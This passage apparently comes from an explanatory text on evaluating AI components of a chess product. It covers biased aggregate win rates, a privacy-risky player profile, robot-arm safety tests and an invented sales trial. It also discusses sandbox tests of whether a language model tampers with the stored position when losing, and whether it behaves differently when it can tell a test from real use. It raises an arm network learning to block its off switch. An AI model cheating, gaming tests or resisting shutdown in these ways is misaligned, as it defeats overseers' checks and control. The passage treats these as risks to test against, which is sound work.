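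| General language model | People, software, rules and much else | Whatever its messages and tools can reach | Whatever its earlier training rewarded, and any new goal | Limits on its tools; trials in an isolated copy; all the earlier tests |

The error model can make the engine stronger against some opponents and weaker against others. Suppose the engine's win rate rises by 10 percentage points against beginners and falls by 5 against masters. If two thirds of the test opponents are beginners and the rest are masters, the overall win rate rises by 5 points, which hides the loss against masters. The company should report results for each group separately.

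The company cannot measure the added risk from the player profile by running matches, because the profile can harm someone without affecting any game. The company can test how reliably the profile identifies a person's other accounts, but not what an employee or a thief might do with that information. It needs to control who can see the profile and how long it is stored.

The arm needs physical tests of its force and stopping distance, because a few hundred games without an injury give little evidence about the risk of a rare accident. If the camera also feeds the network that controls the arm, a tester can check whether the network responds to someone reaching for the off switch. The network receives the live picture of the hand in a random half of the trials. In the rest, it receives a recording without the hand, while a separate safety sensor continues to protect the person.

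If the arm moves differently, the network has responded to the hand or to something that appears with it. The change could be desirable, since the arm ought to slow down near people. If the arm sped up to finish its move or blocked the switch, that would be a warning, and the company should check whether training had counted stopped games as losses.

For the chat channel, the company needs to test the profile and the messages together. Suppose it sells chess lessons, and a trial gives these invented results:

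| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 4% buy lessons | 6% buy lessons |
| Profile | 4% buy lessons | 11% buy lessons |

The profile has no effect without chat, and chat adds 2 points without the profile. Together they add 7 points, so 5 of those come from the combination. The trial would need about 370 players in each of the four groups for those 5 points to be twice their standard error. It would also need to measure whether buyers were glad they had bought the lessons, since helpful advice and pressure can both raise sales.

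With a general language model, no one can complete the second column of the table, so the company has to rely more on limiting what the model can reach. The company could use code to reject the model's illegal moves, and could block the model's access to the stored position and other software. The model could still send chat messages, because the code that rejects illegal moves doesn't check them.

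The company could also run the model in an isolated copy of the system where the stored position can be changed, and record whether the model tries to change the position when it is losing. Repeating the test with differently worded instructions would show whether cheating depends on the wording. A model that never cheats in these tests might still cheat under other instructions, or if it could tell the copy from the real system.

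The EU's rules for general-purpose models matter only at this last stage, and they apply mainly to the language model's developer. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company that builds such a model into a product is responsible for the product as an AI system. The company takes on a model provider's duties only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computation used to train it originally. Training the model further on every customer's chess games would normally take far less computation, but data protection law would still apply to those games.
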